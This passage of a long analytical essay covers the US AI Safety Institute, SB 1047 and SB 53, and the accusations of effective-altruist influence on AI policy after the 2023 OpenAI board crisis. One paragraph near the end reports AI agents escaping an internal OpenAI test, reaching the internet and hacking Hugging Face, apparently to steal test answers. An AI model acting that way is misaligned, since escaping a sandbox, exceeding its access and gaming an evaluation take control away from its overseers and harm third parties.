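People who had little in common with Andreessen or Cruz also used the letter. Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology's social effects, cited it in its *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024) to argue that many AI safety methods "lack scientific validity". The institute wanted NIST to build better methods that also protected people's rights.

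When the administration named the first leaders of NIST's institute in February 2024, VentureBeat reported that officials had still disclosed few details of how it would work or who would pay for it. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, called it an "unfunded mandate" and said she knew of no plans for research grants. But she was pleased that it was part of NIST, whose staff she called "sort of the adults in the room".

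The six members who had signed the December letter questioning NIST weren't trying to stop the institute, and half of them later asked Congress to give NIST more money for it. On 22 February Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte led a request for another $10 million to establish the institute, and Zoe Lofgren joined them, according to Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024). In March Senator Schumer announced that NIST would receive up to $10 million for the institute.

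### Paul Christiano and the AI Safety Institute

On the day of Schumer's announcement, VentureBeat reported that NIST employees were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to a senior post at the institute. The order to appoint him reportedly came directly from the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, whose department includes NIST. One source said officials had rushed Christiano through the hiring process without telling staff.

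The employees reportedly feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. The article attributed this to "at least two sources with direct knowledge", whom it did not name. It did not say whether the sources worked at NIST, and it neither named nor counted the employees threatening to leave. Some staff probably did object, but the article's evidence would fit anything from two unhappy employees to a real revolt.

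VentureBeat also quoted Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, who called Christiano "extremely qualified" to examine whether AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as Biden's order had asked NIST to do. Kaushik wrote on social media that quick hiring was something to celebrate because the order's deadlines required it. But he understood why NIST's scientists were apprehensive, since their work had always been "highly grounded" and the institute was now supposed to measure "hypothetical risks". He hoped Raimondo would reconsider if the agency was going to lose its best scientists over the appointment.

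This objection is better than the one about effective altruism. NIST is used to measuring things that exist, such as the strength of a material or the error rate of a face-recognition system. Nobody wants to observe a model actually helping someone build a weapon, so a test of whether it could has to use a substitute, and the test's designer has to decide what counts as a warning sign. A designer who expects a catastrophe might count weaker evidence. The usual protection is to publish the method, which works whatever the designer believes because others can repeat the test and dispute it.

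A week after VentureBeat's report, The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* combined the Christiano dispute, RAND's part in the order, and a State Department-funded report that had recommended possible jail time for unauthorised AI development. It presented all three as the work of "new age ideologues". It said that Christiano put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 50%, but the social media post it embedded gave his estimate as a 50% chance of doom once AI systems reach human-level intelligence. The Daily Beast also put Open Philanthropy's funding of RAND at $25 million, though the two gifts on record total $16 million.

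Both articles used Bankman-Fried to explain why effective altruism was controversial, and neither mentioned Altman's firing. The omission is striking in the Daily Beast's case because four months earlier it had accused "doomsayers" of hijacking OpenAI, where Christiano had run the language model alignment team. He had also helped to pioneer reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers.

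In mid-April, Raimondo appointed him anyway, as the institute's head of AI safety and one of five new members of its leadership. The U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, said he would design and run tests of frontier models, focusing on capabilities relevant to national security. It listed his work on human feedback and on outside testing of models, but did not address the reported objections. Locascio, who ran the agency whose staff were supposedly in revolt, said she was "very pleased". But SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) said in its headline that the five included "an AI 'doomer'".

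The institute also outlasted the order that led to it. Fortune described it as "effectively done for" in February 2025, when the Trump administration was reportedly planning to dismiss up to 500 NIST employees. But in July 2026 its successor, CAISI, was still responsible for developing tests of advanced AI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

### Why critics went after the sponsors

Reporters needed very little help to document effective altruism's connections. Open Philanthropy published its grants, Horizon named its fellows, and many people in the movement had public profiles on its websites. VentureBeat's reporter described missing the story in December, then finding it through an internet search and the movement's forum. The findings ranged from RAND's funding to an information security book club that an Anthropic executive ran for effective altruists.

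Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, federal agencies can borrow specialists from universities and think tanks, which usually keep paying them. The Washington Examiner used records requests to show, in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), that Matheny brought in Benjamin Buchanan this way while working in the White House. Buchanan came from CSET, which Matheny had founded with Open Philanthropy's money. In 2024, Cruz wrote to federal agencies to complain that AI fellows hired under the act might be serving their organisations' funders.

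Buchanan told the paper that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He also said that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner conceded that ties to CSET did not mean CSET's donors were dictating anyone's views, because donors often choose people who already agree with them. It added that some people say this still gives rich people's preferences more weight in policy. That seems right, and it would apply equally to the companies and investors who opposed AI rules.

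Criticizing a proposal's sponsors was also easier than criticizing its terms. Someone who thought Biden's reporting rules were bad policy would have had to say which reports cost too much or why the government didn't need them. Attacking RAND required neither. Objections to Open Philanthropy could also unite Politico's sources, who wanted Congress to deal with present harms such as racial bias, with Cruz, who thought rules against such harms were a pretext for censorship.

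Nevo had a fairly good answer to the list of connections. He told VentureBeat that effective altruists had until recently been one of the main groups working on AI safety and security, so anyone with long experience in the field had probably dealt with them. If so, a connection is weak evidence that an expert's advice is biased, and a government that avoided everyone who had one would lose much of the available expertise. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* noted that some of Horizon's fellows had criticised apocalyptic arguments about AI and opposed burdensome regulation.

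It was reasonable for Congress to ask about funding, though, because few legislators or their staff can judge whether a test for dangerous biological knowledge is any good, and people who can't assess advice often look at who is giving it. The trouble came when the inquiry stopped at funding. A policy expert told VentureBeat's reporter that anyone not looking for the movement's influence was "missing the story". By then, someone could write at length about the order's reporting rules and say almost nothing about whether they would work.

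### The case for regulation

European legislators drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the crisis. When the board fired Altman, the European Union was in the final negotiations on its AI Act, and the talks had stalled over foundation models, which are large models like OpenAI's that people can adapt to many tasks. The European Parliament wanted binding rules for them, while France, Germany and Italy wanted companies to follow codes of conduct. The Parliament's negotiators had walked out of a meeting in protest, according to Silicon UK's *Sam Altman Ouster Adds Fuel To EU AI Regulation Debate*. On Monday 20 November, while OpenAI's staff were signing their letter, news broke that the three governments had agreed a joint paper in favour of "mandatory self-regulation".

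Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, said the drama "shows us that we cannot rely on voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders". Fortune's *Sam Altman’s ouster brings EU regulatory debates into the limelight* (2023), a Reuters report, also quoted Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch minister for digitalisation, who thought the lack of transparency and the dependence on a few powerful companies showed that regulation was necessary. Gary Marcus, an AI expert at New York University, argued that companies whose governance was "deeply conflicted" could not regulate themselves, and begged European legislators not to gut the act.

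Their argument has an advantage over the effective-altruism explanation because it doesn't depend on why the directors acted. The public had no say in what happened, whether the directors were right about Altman and a company's board had failed to hold its chief executive to account, or they were wrong and four people had nearly destroyed one of the world's most important AI companies without having to explain themselves.

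Bill Echikson, writing for the think tank CEPA, suggested a weaker version of the argument, in which negotiators might tell the three governments that "even the Open AI board shares our fears". This relied on the common belief that the directors thought Altman was moving too fast, which the later testimony did not support. France's digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, responded to the crisis by inviting Altman and his team to France.

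The Parliament largely got its way. In December negotiators agreed on binding rules for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. A code of practice still became an important part of the system, but legal duties on companies now backed it. The crisis gave people who already wanted binding rules a vivid and timely example, but how much it affected the outcome is doubtful. Legislators had toughened the bill after ChatGPT appeared, and Benifei's side had walked out before the board fired Altman. Supporters of binding rules also had other arguments. Marcus, Hinton and Bengio, for example, signed an open letter warning that a single unsafe model could endanger the public, so a voluntary consensus would not be enough, according to The Innovator.

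Not everyone alarmed by OpenAI's lack of accountability wanted more government regulation. IAI's *We need to democratize AI* objected to leaving everyone at the mercy of four board members, but it also criticized the "sluggish bureaucracy of state regulation" and favored a form of corporate governance that could better claim to represent humanity.

In May 2024, Toner and McCauley called for government regulation of AI companies in the Economist article that accused Altman of creating a toxic culture. Business Insider reported that they stood by their decision to remove him but argued that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves. Their experience gave this argument some weight, because even a board as powerful as OpenAI's had lost to the chief executive within five days.

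These directors may have lost because they handled the firing badly, and a better-prepared board might have won. That hardly supports self-regulation, which would then depend on every AI company having directors skilled enough to defeat its staff, investors and largest business partner.

Toner proposed moderate measures. In a TED talk, she called for companies to report incidents and for outside auditors to check their work so that they "aren't just grading their own homework", according to OODA Loop. Neither idea requires anyone to believe that AI could cause human extinction or to slow down its development. But Toner was now the best-known of the directors who had fired Altman, and people who thought she had tried to wreck OpenAI for effective altruism had a reason to distrust any rule she recommended. By then, California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the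 largest AI models.

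## California's SB 1047 and the charge of a hidden agenda

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, less than three months after Altman's return to OpenAI. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic dangers and publish safety plans. It would not have paused AI development or required the licences Altman had asked Congress for in 2023. Many people in the industry still attacked it as an effective-altruist plan to take control of AI.

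### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version that reached the governor, applied to "covered models". Until 2027, these were models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, costing more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. They also included models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on extra data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would set the computing thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would stay in the law and change only with inflation.

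The bill required developers to guard against "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The term also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

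Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse and be able to shut it down promptly. The developer also had to write a safety plan describing its tests and the conditions for a shutdown, publish the plan with sensitive parts removed, and follow it. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and it had to report any safety incident to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. From 2026, an outside auditor would check the developer's compliance every year.

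The attorney general could sue developers that broke these rules. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for later violations. The attorney general could also seek damages or a court order.

Under the bill, developers could not stop employees from telling the state about violations or unreasonable risks, or punish them for doing so. The Markup (2024) noted that Meta, Microsoft and Google had said little about this protection in their long letters to lawmakers.

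To see how the thresholds worked, suppose computing costs $1 per 10^18 operations, so that 10^26 operations cost $100 million. Company A trains a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations for $110 million. It has all the duties described above, and a first violation that causes harm could cost it up to $11 million, plus any damages. Company B trains a model with 0.9 × 10^26 operations for $90 million and has none of these duties, even if its model turns out to be more dangerous than A's.

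If the price of computing then halved, a newcomer could repeat A's training run for $55 million without being covered. This weakens an argument by Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, that technical progress would soon bring many small developers under the bill. Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, also asked whether the $100 million included salaries and data. Under the final text, only computing costs counted. His colleague Martin Casado made a better objection, that $100 million is not much in AI and some startups he worked with would soon train models on that scale.

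### How the bill shrank

In the spring, the bill had also covered some models trained with less than 10^26 operations, according to an analysis by the Senate Judiciary Committee. Legislators had added the $100 million test by June.

They made larger concessions in August, amending the bill on the 19th and the 22nd, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*. Developers had previously needed to give "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause catastrophic harm, as The Nation (2024) reported. The amended bill instead required "reasonable care", a standard from ordinary negligence law, and developers no longer had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. The amendments also replaced a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models within an existing agency, as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* described.

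### The sponsors and their money

The bill's three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Encode Justice was a youth movement. According to Scott Alexander's newsletter Astral Codex Ten, Economic Security California Action belonged to a progressive group that contributed CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster for researchers.

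Critics focused on the Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher, ran the center, which had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the technology site Pirate Wires. Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, said the center had created the fund partly because Wiener and other policymakers kept asking for help. He said the fund gave technical advice, while Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. Wiener had become interested in the subject at "AI salons" in San Francisco, according to the NZ Herald.

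Pirate Wires also accused Hendrycks of a conflict of interest. In July his company Gray Swan launched tools for testing AI models, which developers might have bought to comply with the bill. Hendrycks replied that Gray Swan did not plan to offer the audits the bill required. This only partly answered the charge, since a developer could have used Gray Swan's tools and hired a different auditor. He then said he would divest, and Astral Codex Ten reported that he gave away about $20 million in shares, which makes it less likely that he backed the bill for money.

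### Attacks on the sponsors' motives

The Senate first passed the bill on 21 May. Five days later Daniel Jeffries, who runs an AI startup, made the hidden-agenda charge explicitly on X. He wrote that he had listened to Hendrycks for several hours and found him charming but "good at masking his intentions", and that the bill was "conceived to sound simple and measured while its real intentions are much darker". Jeffries thought its real aims were to confine advanced AI to a few companies under government control, destroy open-source AI and leave developers liable for misuse forever. He based this partly on the bill's text and partly on Hendrycks's belief, as Jeffries reported it, that there was an 80% chance of AI killing everyone.

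In mid-2024 the newsletter From the New World called the Center for AI Safety an "SBF-funded doomersayer non-profit", referring to Sam Bankman-Fried. Goldman (2024) reported in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* that Garry Tan, chief executive of the startup incubator Y Combinator, replied to a list of the bill's supporters with "EA just doing EA things".

In August the policy writer Dean Ball made a longer case in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, claiming that the center had drafted the bill "in all but name". He attributed Wiener's support partly to the movement's long influence over him, citing Open Philanthropy's funding of the campaign for more housing that Wiener championed. Ball wrote that most of the movement's policy ideas amounted to "put us in charge of AI development and AI chips".

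That month Casado discussed the bill on a podcast with Sriram Krishnan, who also worked at Andreessen Horowitz. In Krishnan's transcript, *SB 1047 passes the CA house*, Casado applied Andreessen's story of the Baptists and bootleggers to the bill. He said the bill's funding came from billionaires who were influenced by the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and "tied up" with effective altruism. Krishnan was struck that "one sort of minor extremist school of thought" could almost become law.

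Jeffries, Ball, Casado and Krishnan did not mention Altman's firing in these attacks. It would have been an obvious example for Ball, who was arguing that effective altruists seek power, or for Casado, who was giving a short history of "doomer" money. They relied instead on grants, Bostrom's book and Andreessen's 2023 argument, which all predated the crisis. Their audiences may have been readier to believe them because of what had happened at OpenAI, but there is no evidence of this in what the four said.

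Two of the bill's supporters brought up OpenAI's old board. After the veto, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Sad times for AI safety* that the board now looked to many people "100% vindicated" in fearing that Altman would move OpenAI away from its nonprofit mission. Astral Codex Ten mentioned that the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, an ally of the bill's supporters, was married to Tasha McCauley, who had been on the board.

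Much of the supposed agenda was public. Casado himself told listeners that the center's website stated its goal of protecting humanity from existential risk. Ball had better evidence that the sponsors wanted more than the bill contained. He wrote that the center had earlier proposed strict rules for models trained with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of SB 1047's threshold. Anyone who knew this could reasonably fear that the bill was a first step toward stricter rules.

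But people often support a weak law while hoping for a stronger one, and the center hadn't hidden the stronger proposal. The bill's final text also limited regulators' power. From 2027, they could have lowered the threshold for the number of operations as far as they liked, but the law would still have applied to a newly trained model only if it cost more than $100 million. Only the Legislature could have changed the cost threshold.

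### Objections that needed no hidden motive

Many opponents said little or nothing about the sponsors' motives. Many of them worried about open-source models. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, argued that the shutdown requirement would effectively destroy open-source AI. This was wrong about the final text, which applied the requirement only to copies the developer controlled.

The ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk was a more serious problem for open models. A company that gives its model away can't take it back or control what others do with it, so its lawyers might advise against releasing it. Casado thought Meta would stop releasing its models, which many startups depended on. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, agreed that developers should be more accountable. But he pointed out that public bodies, charities and groups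 of researchers might also train models large enough for the bill to cover.

Opponents also disliked the liability rules, which Midha compared to blaming a carmaker for every accident caused by a driver who had modified the car. That overstated the bill, which made developers liable for failing to take reasonable care, not for every misuse. Supporters had a good reason for putting some responsibility on developers. Astral Codex Ten argued that if a terrorist fine-tuned a model to help make a weapon, rules for the terrorist would achieve very little.

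"Reasonable care" was hard to define for such a new technology. Under the final text, a court could compare a developer's safety plan with those of companies that had similarly powerful models. Casado feared that Anthropic, which spent heavily on safety, would in effect set the standard for everyone else.

The state's role was also in dispute. OpenAI told Newsom that federal rules would avoid a confusing patchwork of state laws, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI also argued that biological and nuclear weapons were matters of national security and so better left to the federal government, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported. Congress had passed no such rules, so in practice leaving the matter to the federal government meant having none for the time being.

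The politicians who opposed the bill made similar arguments. Eight California members of Congress wrote to Newsom in August that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical". Zoe Lofgren, one of its most prominent critics in Congress, objected to the thin evidence behind it, its arbitrary thresholds and its liability for what later users did. Six months earlier, she and the Republican Jay Obernolte, who also opposed the bill, had asked for more money for the federal AI Safety Institute. They evidently didn't regard all work on AI safety as a front for effective altruism.

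Some of the objections to the bill were mistaken. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) found that opponents had misdescribed the perjury clause, the shutdown requirement, the safety standard and which developers the bill covered. For example, *From the New World* had written that the bill would "incarcerate developers who fail to predict how their AI models will be used", but the perjury clause applied to false statements to the state, not failed predictions.

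Wiener called SB 1047 "a light touch, basic safety bill". In early July he published a reply to what he called "inaccurate, inflammatory statements" by Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz. Other critics wanted him to address present harms such as deepfakes. He answered that separate bills already did so and said, "You can't do everything in one bill". Hendrycks argued that most companies were already testing their models to comply with Biden's executive order, which a later president could rescind, as Trump soon did.

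Hendrycks also said that venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill "irrespective of its content". This was an attack on motives too, and not entirely fair to people like Casado, who had raised specific objections.

The companies' positions count against one popular version of the charge, that the bill was what Midha had called "blatant regulatory capture". OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it, though they were among the companies that could most easily have afforded to comply. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that such regulation was premature. The company later proposed changes and in August gave the bill lukewarm support, which would be surprising if it had planned the bill with its allies.

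### The votes and the veto

The Senate had passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the amended version on 28 August by 49 votes to 15, according to Astral Codex Ten, though FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists 48 votes in favour. The Senate approved it the next day by 29 votes to 9, so opposition there had grown while the bill was getting weaker. By then, a Senate analysis listed more than three opponents for every supporter, Pluribus News reported, though polls suggested that voters liked the bill.

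Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that it ignored whether a model was being used in a risky setting and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

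Newsom did not repeat the hidden-agenda charge. He called the bill "well-intentioned" and agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He also rejected two of the opponents' main arguments by disagreeing with people who saw no problem to solve and saying that a California-only approach might well be warranted.

Newsom's argument about small models seemed to call for a broader law than the one he was vetoing. Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone held this view. But Casado had made a similar argument a month earlier, saying that a small model trained on sensitive data could be far more dangerous than a large general one. He had concluded that the state should regulate uses of AI, and Newsom's complaint about risky settings suggests the same conclusion.

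Supporters of the bill suspected other reasons for the veto. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* named Andreessen Horowitz, which had hired a confidant of Newsom's as a lobbyist, and Ron Conway, who was close to the governor and reportedly lobbied hard against the bill. Conway directly links the two disputes, because he had also urged Altman to fight OpenAI's board in 2023. But he had stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and the French AI company Mistral, and could have opposed the bill even if the crisis had never happened.

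Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, gave KQED a less sinister explanation for the veto. He said few people in Sacramento could judge the bill's technical effects, and a veto may have seemed the safer choice when so many people in the industry called the bill dangerous.

If Kousser is right, the hidden-agenda charge could have mattered even if it did not persuade Newsom. It gave investors and founders a simple reason to join the opposition, and the number of opponents worried politicians who could not settle the technical questions themselves. But founders who feared for open models or their own businesses already had enough reason to object, and nobody can tell how many would have stayed quiet without the charge.

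The charge probably did make compromise harder, because people who already thought the sponsors were lying could treat each concession as another trick. From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* admitted that the August amendments had improved the bill by removing criminal liability, but accused Wiener of delaying them to serve "AI Doom's billionaire donors" and of eliminating the Frontier Model Division in name only. The complaint about the division was partly fair, because the new board would still have approved regulations.

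Ball was more conciliatory after the veto than he had been weeks earlier, when he wrote about "structurally power-seeking" doomerism. In *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he described the AI safety movement as broadly friendly to technology and suggested breaking the bill into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protections and transparency requirements.

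### A narrower law

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was fairly close to what Ball had suggested. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a policy for frontier models, and SB 53 followed (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). He chose Li, who had opposed SB 1047, as one of the advisers. Critics would have found it harder to claim that effective altruists had written this bill in all but name.

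SB 53 also required much less than SB 1047. Frontier companies had to be open about their safety practices and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but they did not need outside audits or a shutdown capability, according to Mission Local. The Center for AI Safety's own newsletter called the bill a "weaker sequel" in *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. An earlier version passed the Senate 37 to 0, and Newsom signed the final one in 2025.

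SB 53 may have succeeded because it was weaker, because the governor's own experts had made such a law easier to accept, or because another year of AI progress had made the risks more believable. These changes happened together, so the comparison can't show how much a less suspicious origin helped. The unanimous Senate vote is not strong evidence that suspicion had faded, since SB 1047 had passed the same chamber almost unanimously before the campaign against it grew.

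In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from an internal test, gained access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face. A state official said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered it. He recalled that critics had called his side "doomers" and "decels" and dismissed their warnings as science fiction, and said his side had turned out to be right.

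He was right about the risk. Casado had argued in 2024 that AI had shown no new kinds of threat and that progress seemed to be slowing, and neither claim has held up well. But SB 1047 might not have required OpenAI to report the incident. The agents had clearly done things nobody asked for, but the bill required a report only if an incident "demonstrably" raised the risk of a critical harm, and OpenAI could have argued that a break-in to steal the answers to a test did not. The bill's yearly audits would have applied either way. Lofgren and Ro Khanna, another Democrat who had opposed the bill, said they did not regret opposing it, and Khanna still wanted regulation to come from the federal government.

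## How safety advocates responded to the suspicion, 2023 to 2026

Opponents of SB 1047 described effective altruists as skilful political operators with a plan. But after the OpenAI crisis, some effective altruists had come to think they were bad at politics, and they disagreed about whether to get better at it or stay out of it.

### The argument on the forum

*Sam Altman / Open AI Discussion Thread* (Salter, 2023) began on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, on the Monday of the crisis. The early comments show how little people knew. One user thought Altman's planned move to Microsoft cast doubt on his stated reasons for building AGI, but backed away from this within half an hour, after someone suggested that Altman might be trying to stop OpenAI from collapsing.

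The sharpest criticism came in early December from the computer engineer Wei Dai, who wrote that effective altruism seemed to have "tried to 'play politics'" with Altman and OpenAI. In Wei Dai's account, the movement had given Altman money and credibility in exchange for a board seat, without good reason to trust him, and had then hardly criticised him. Toner had even apologised to Altman for mild criticism in an academic paper. The board then fired him without warning or a chance to justify himself.

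Much of this was fair. Benjamin Hoffman had warned in 2017 that Open Philanthropy was lending its reputation to OpenAI, and WilmerHale later confirmed that the directors had not let Altman answer their concerns. But Wei Dai, an effective altruist, wrote as though the movement had fired Altman, accepting a part of Khosla's story that the later testimony doesn't support.

Another forum post, *Why doesn't EA denounce OpenAI*, also complained about the movement's silence. Its author had yet to hear "any strong voices" explain how effective altruism related to the company and thought this made the movement look hypocritical, but was not sure what denouncing OpenAI would involve.

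The directors' best-known defender was gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, whose reply to Wei Dai received 117 points on the forum, compared with 17 for Wei Dai's comment. Gwern argued that the directors had "a pretty weak hand". Altman had co-founded OpenAI, recruited for it, overseen its contracts with Microsoft and designed a board that could fire him. He could have covered Open Philanthropy's $30 million himself. According to gwern, Altman sincerely gave the directors their power in 2018 and 2019, when nobody expected OpenAI to be worth $90 billion within a few years, and regretted it once the company succeeded. The directors were slow to suspect him because people who want to seize power rarely start by giving it away.

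This explains well why the directors trusted Altman for so long, but it fits Sutskever badly. gwern thought Sutskever had turned against Altman reluctantly, after seeing screenshots, but Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. The defence also excuses the directors too much, since they had not prepared a public case or won over Murati.

The user RyanCarey added that Altman had never given people worried about AI anything close to a board majority. They got one because two or three other directors left and Sutskever changed sides. This fits with how the board shrank in 2023, though gwern thought some earlier boards might have been just as closely divided.

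A few people in the field were pleased with the firing. In *Dialogue on the Claim*, a discussion on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, one participant called the result "a pretty clearly positive outcome overall" because the leaders most focused on racing to AGI were leaving OpenAI for Microsoft. This argument applied for only a few days because those leaders never moved to Microsoft.

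### What to do differently

Wei Dai could not decide whether effective altruists should "play politics harder/better" or "play politics less and be principled more". Over the following months, people made suggestions of both kinds.

Few people disputed that the directors should have explained themselves better. One user in another forum thread, *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors*, wrote that several minor fibs to different directors would "technically fit" the board's complaint about candour, but that the complaint was "very cryptic without further clarification and examples". Wei Dai thought the explanations should have started years earlier. In Dai's view, the directors could have asked Altman to say publicly that he did not trust his future self, so that people would sympathise with them if they ever had to act. Dai thought OpenAI could also have encouraged current and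 former employees to criticise it, and the public would then have known why a group of them had left to found Anthropic.

Wei Dai suggested, more drastically, that effective altruists could have stayed out of OpenAI altogether, criticised it from outside and pushed for government regulation. If they did back Altman, they should have insisted publicly on their right to criticise him, and used it often. Staying out would have spared the movement the charge that it had taken over OpenAI's board. It probably wouldn't have prevented the wider suspicion, since Politico's October 2023 article was mainly about grants and congressional fellows.

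Others wanted more disclosure. *Adversarialness, honesty, attribution; re*, a comment about how to talk to officials in Washington, argued that society should get to know "who we are, who's behind what, and what we're generally up to". It predicted that hiding such things would eventually undermine the people who hid them. Horizon's experience suggests that disclosure also has to be prominent, since Fortune called its influence covert even though Horizon had listed its fellows on its website.

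Some people went further and argued that advocates should say everything they feared. *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a LessWrong dialogue from shortly before the board fired Altman, responded to a post by the AI safety company Conjecture that had accused many people in the field of lying. One speaker agreed that people who don't state their full beliefs make it harder for others to be honest. For example, if most experts who fear extinction talk in public only about fraud and bias, the one who mentions extinction sounds like a crank. The crisis made this debate more urgent.

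Holding back also gives the hidden-agenda charge some truth. During the fight over SB 1047, *The Past and Future of AI Safety* accused effective altruists of "reframing the arguments for legislation to slow or stop AI". It is much harder to accuse an advocate of this if they have already said that AI might kill everyone and that incident reporting would help a little. But opponents can use frank statements against a modest bill. Jeffries, for example, treated Hendrycks's reported pessimism about AI as a sign that SB 1047 had a darker purpose.

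### Leaving the label behind

Many people stopped calling themselves effective altruists, a shift that had started before the crisis. According to Wei Dai, after FTX collapsed, people at OpenAI had discussed dissociating the company from the movement.

*The Soul of EA is in Trouble*, a forum post, described former effective altruists who now identified only as people working on AI safety, and called this "less of a trend and more of a tidal wave". The post warned that the change would be dangerous if it went too far, but attributed it to a desire to build political alliances much larger than a niche philosophy could support, rather than to shame.

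Anthropic's leaders distanced themselves from effective altruism. In 2025 the company's president, Daniela Amodei, told Wired, "I don't identify with that terminology", and Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined the company early, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that Dario Amodei has also insisted in interviews that he is not a member of the movement.

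Their ties to the movement were easy to find. Daniela Amodei's husband, Karnofsky, had led Open Philanthropy and by then worked at Anthropic. Askell had been married to William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders. Dario Amodei was one of the first 50 people to sign the movement's best-known pledge, to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities.

The denials may still have been sincere, since someone can share many of a movement's ideas, and even marry one of its leaders, without wanting to belong to it. Daniela Amodei made a similar point in a later interview, comparing her position to agreeing with parts of a political ideology without having a political affiliation. That was a better answer than the one she gave Wired, which some effective altruists had found evasive.

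Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) explained that the foundation had worked mainly for Moskovitz and Tuna but now advised many donors, including a dozen partners in a fund of more than $125 million to reduce lead poisoning. People also kept confusing it with better-known organisations.

The third reason was that "Open" no longer fitted. The foundation had once published notes from nearly every conversation with experts. It still valued openness, but no longer treated it as "the centerpiece of our identity". On the new website, each fund would show a selection of its own grants instead of sharing one central database.

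These reasons are believable, and the post does not mention effective altruism or the attacks on it. But reporters had used the foundation's grant records to trace its influence in Washington. A critic who already suspected the foundation of hiding something could easily see the new name and the loss of the single database as an attempt to become less visible.

### Whether distancing helped

Shortly before the firing, OpenAI's spokesperson said that none of its directors were effective altruists, and the denial went badly. Anthropic's denials fared little better with its critics. In February 2026, after the Wall Street Journal published a profile of Askell, Orlowski (2026) argued in *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots* that the fallout had revealed the movement's influence, which was "previously kept well hidden".

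Politico had reported Karnofsky's marriage and the effective altruism movement's other links to Anthropic more than two years earlier, and Orlowski himself had written about effective altruists at OpenAI in 2023, so the movement's ties to AI companies were not well hidden. But the claim that they were hidden is much easier to believe when a company's leaders say they hardly know the movement.

Other critics treated the name as unimportant. Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism* said that scandals had led many effective altruists to "renounce the name", but that the ideas had survived. It also said that six grantmakers aligned with the movement had given out $1.25 billion in 2025. The philosopher Émile Torres, a fierce critic of the movement, wrote in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026) that Anthropic was "basically an EA organization". A memo circulated in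 the White House that September named both Amodeis as builders of the movement's network.

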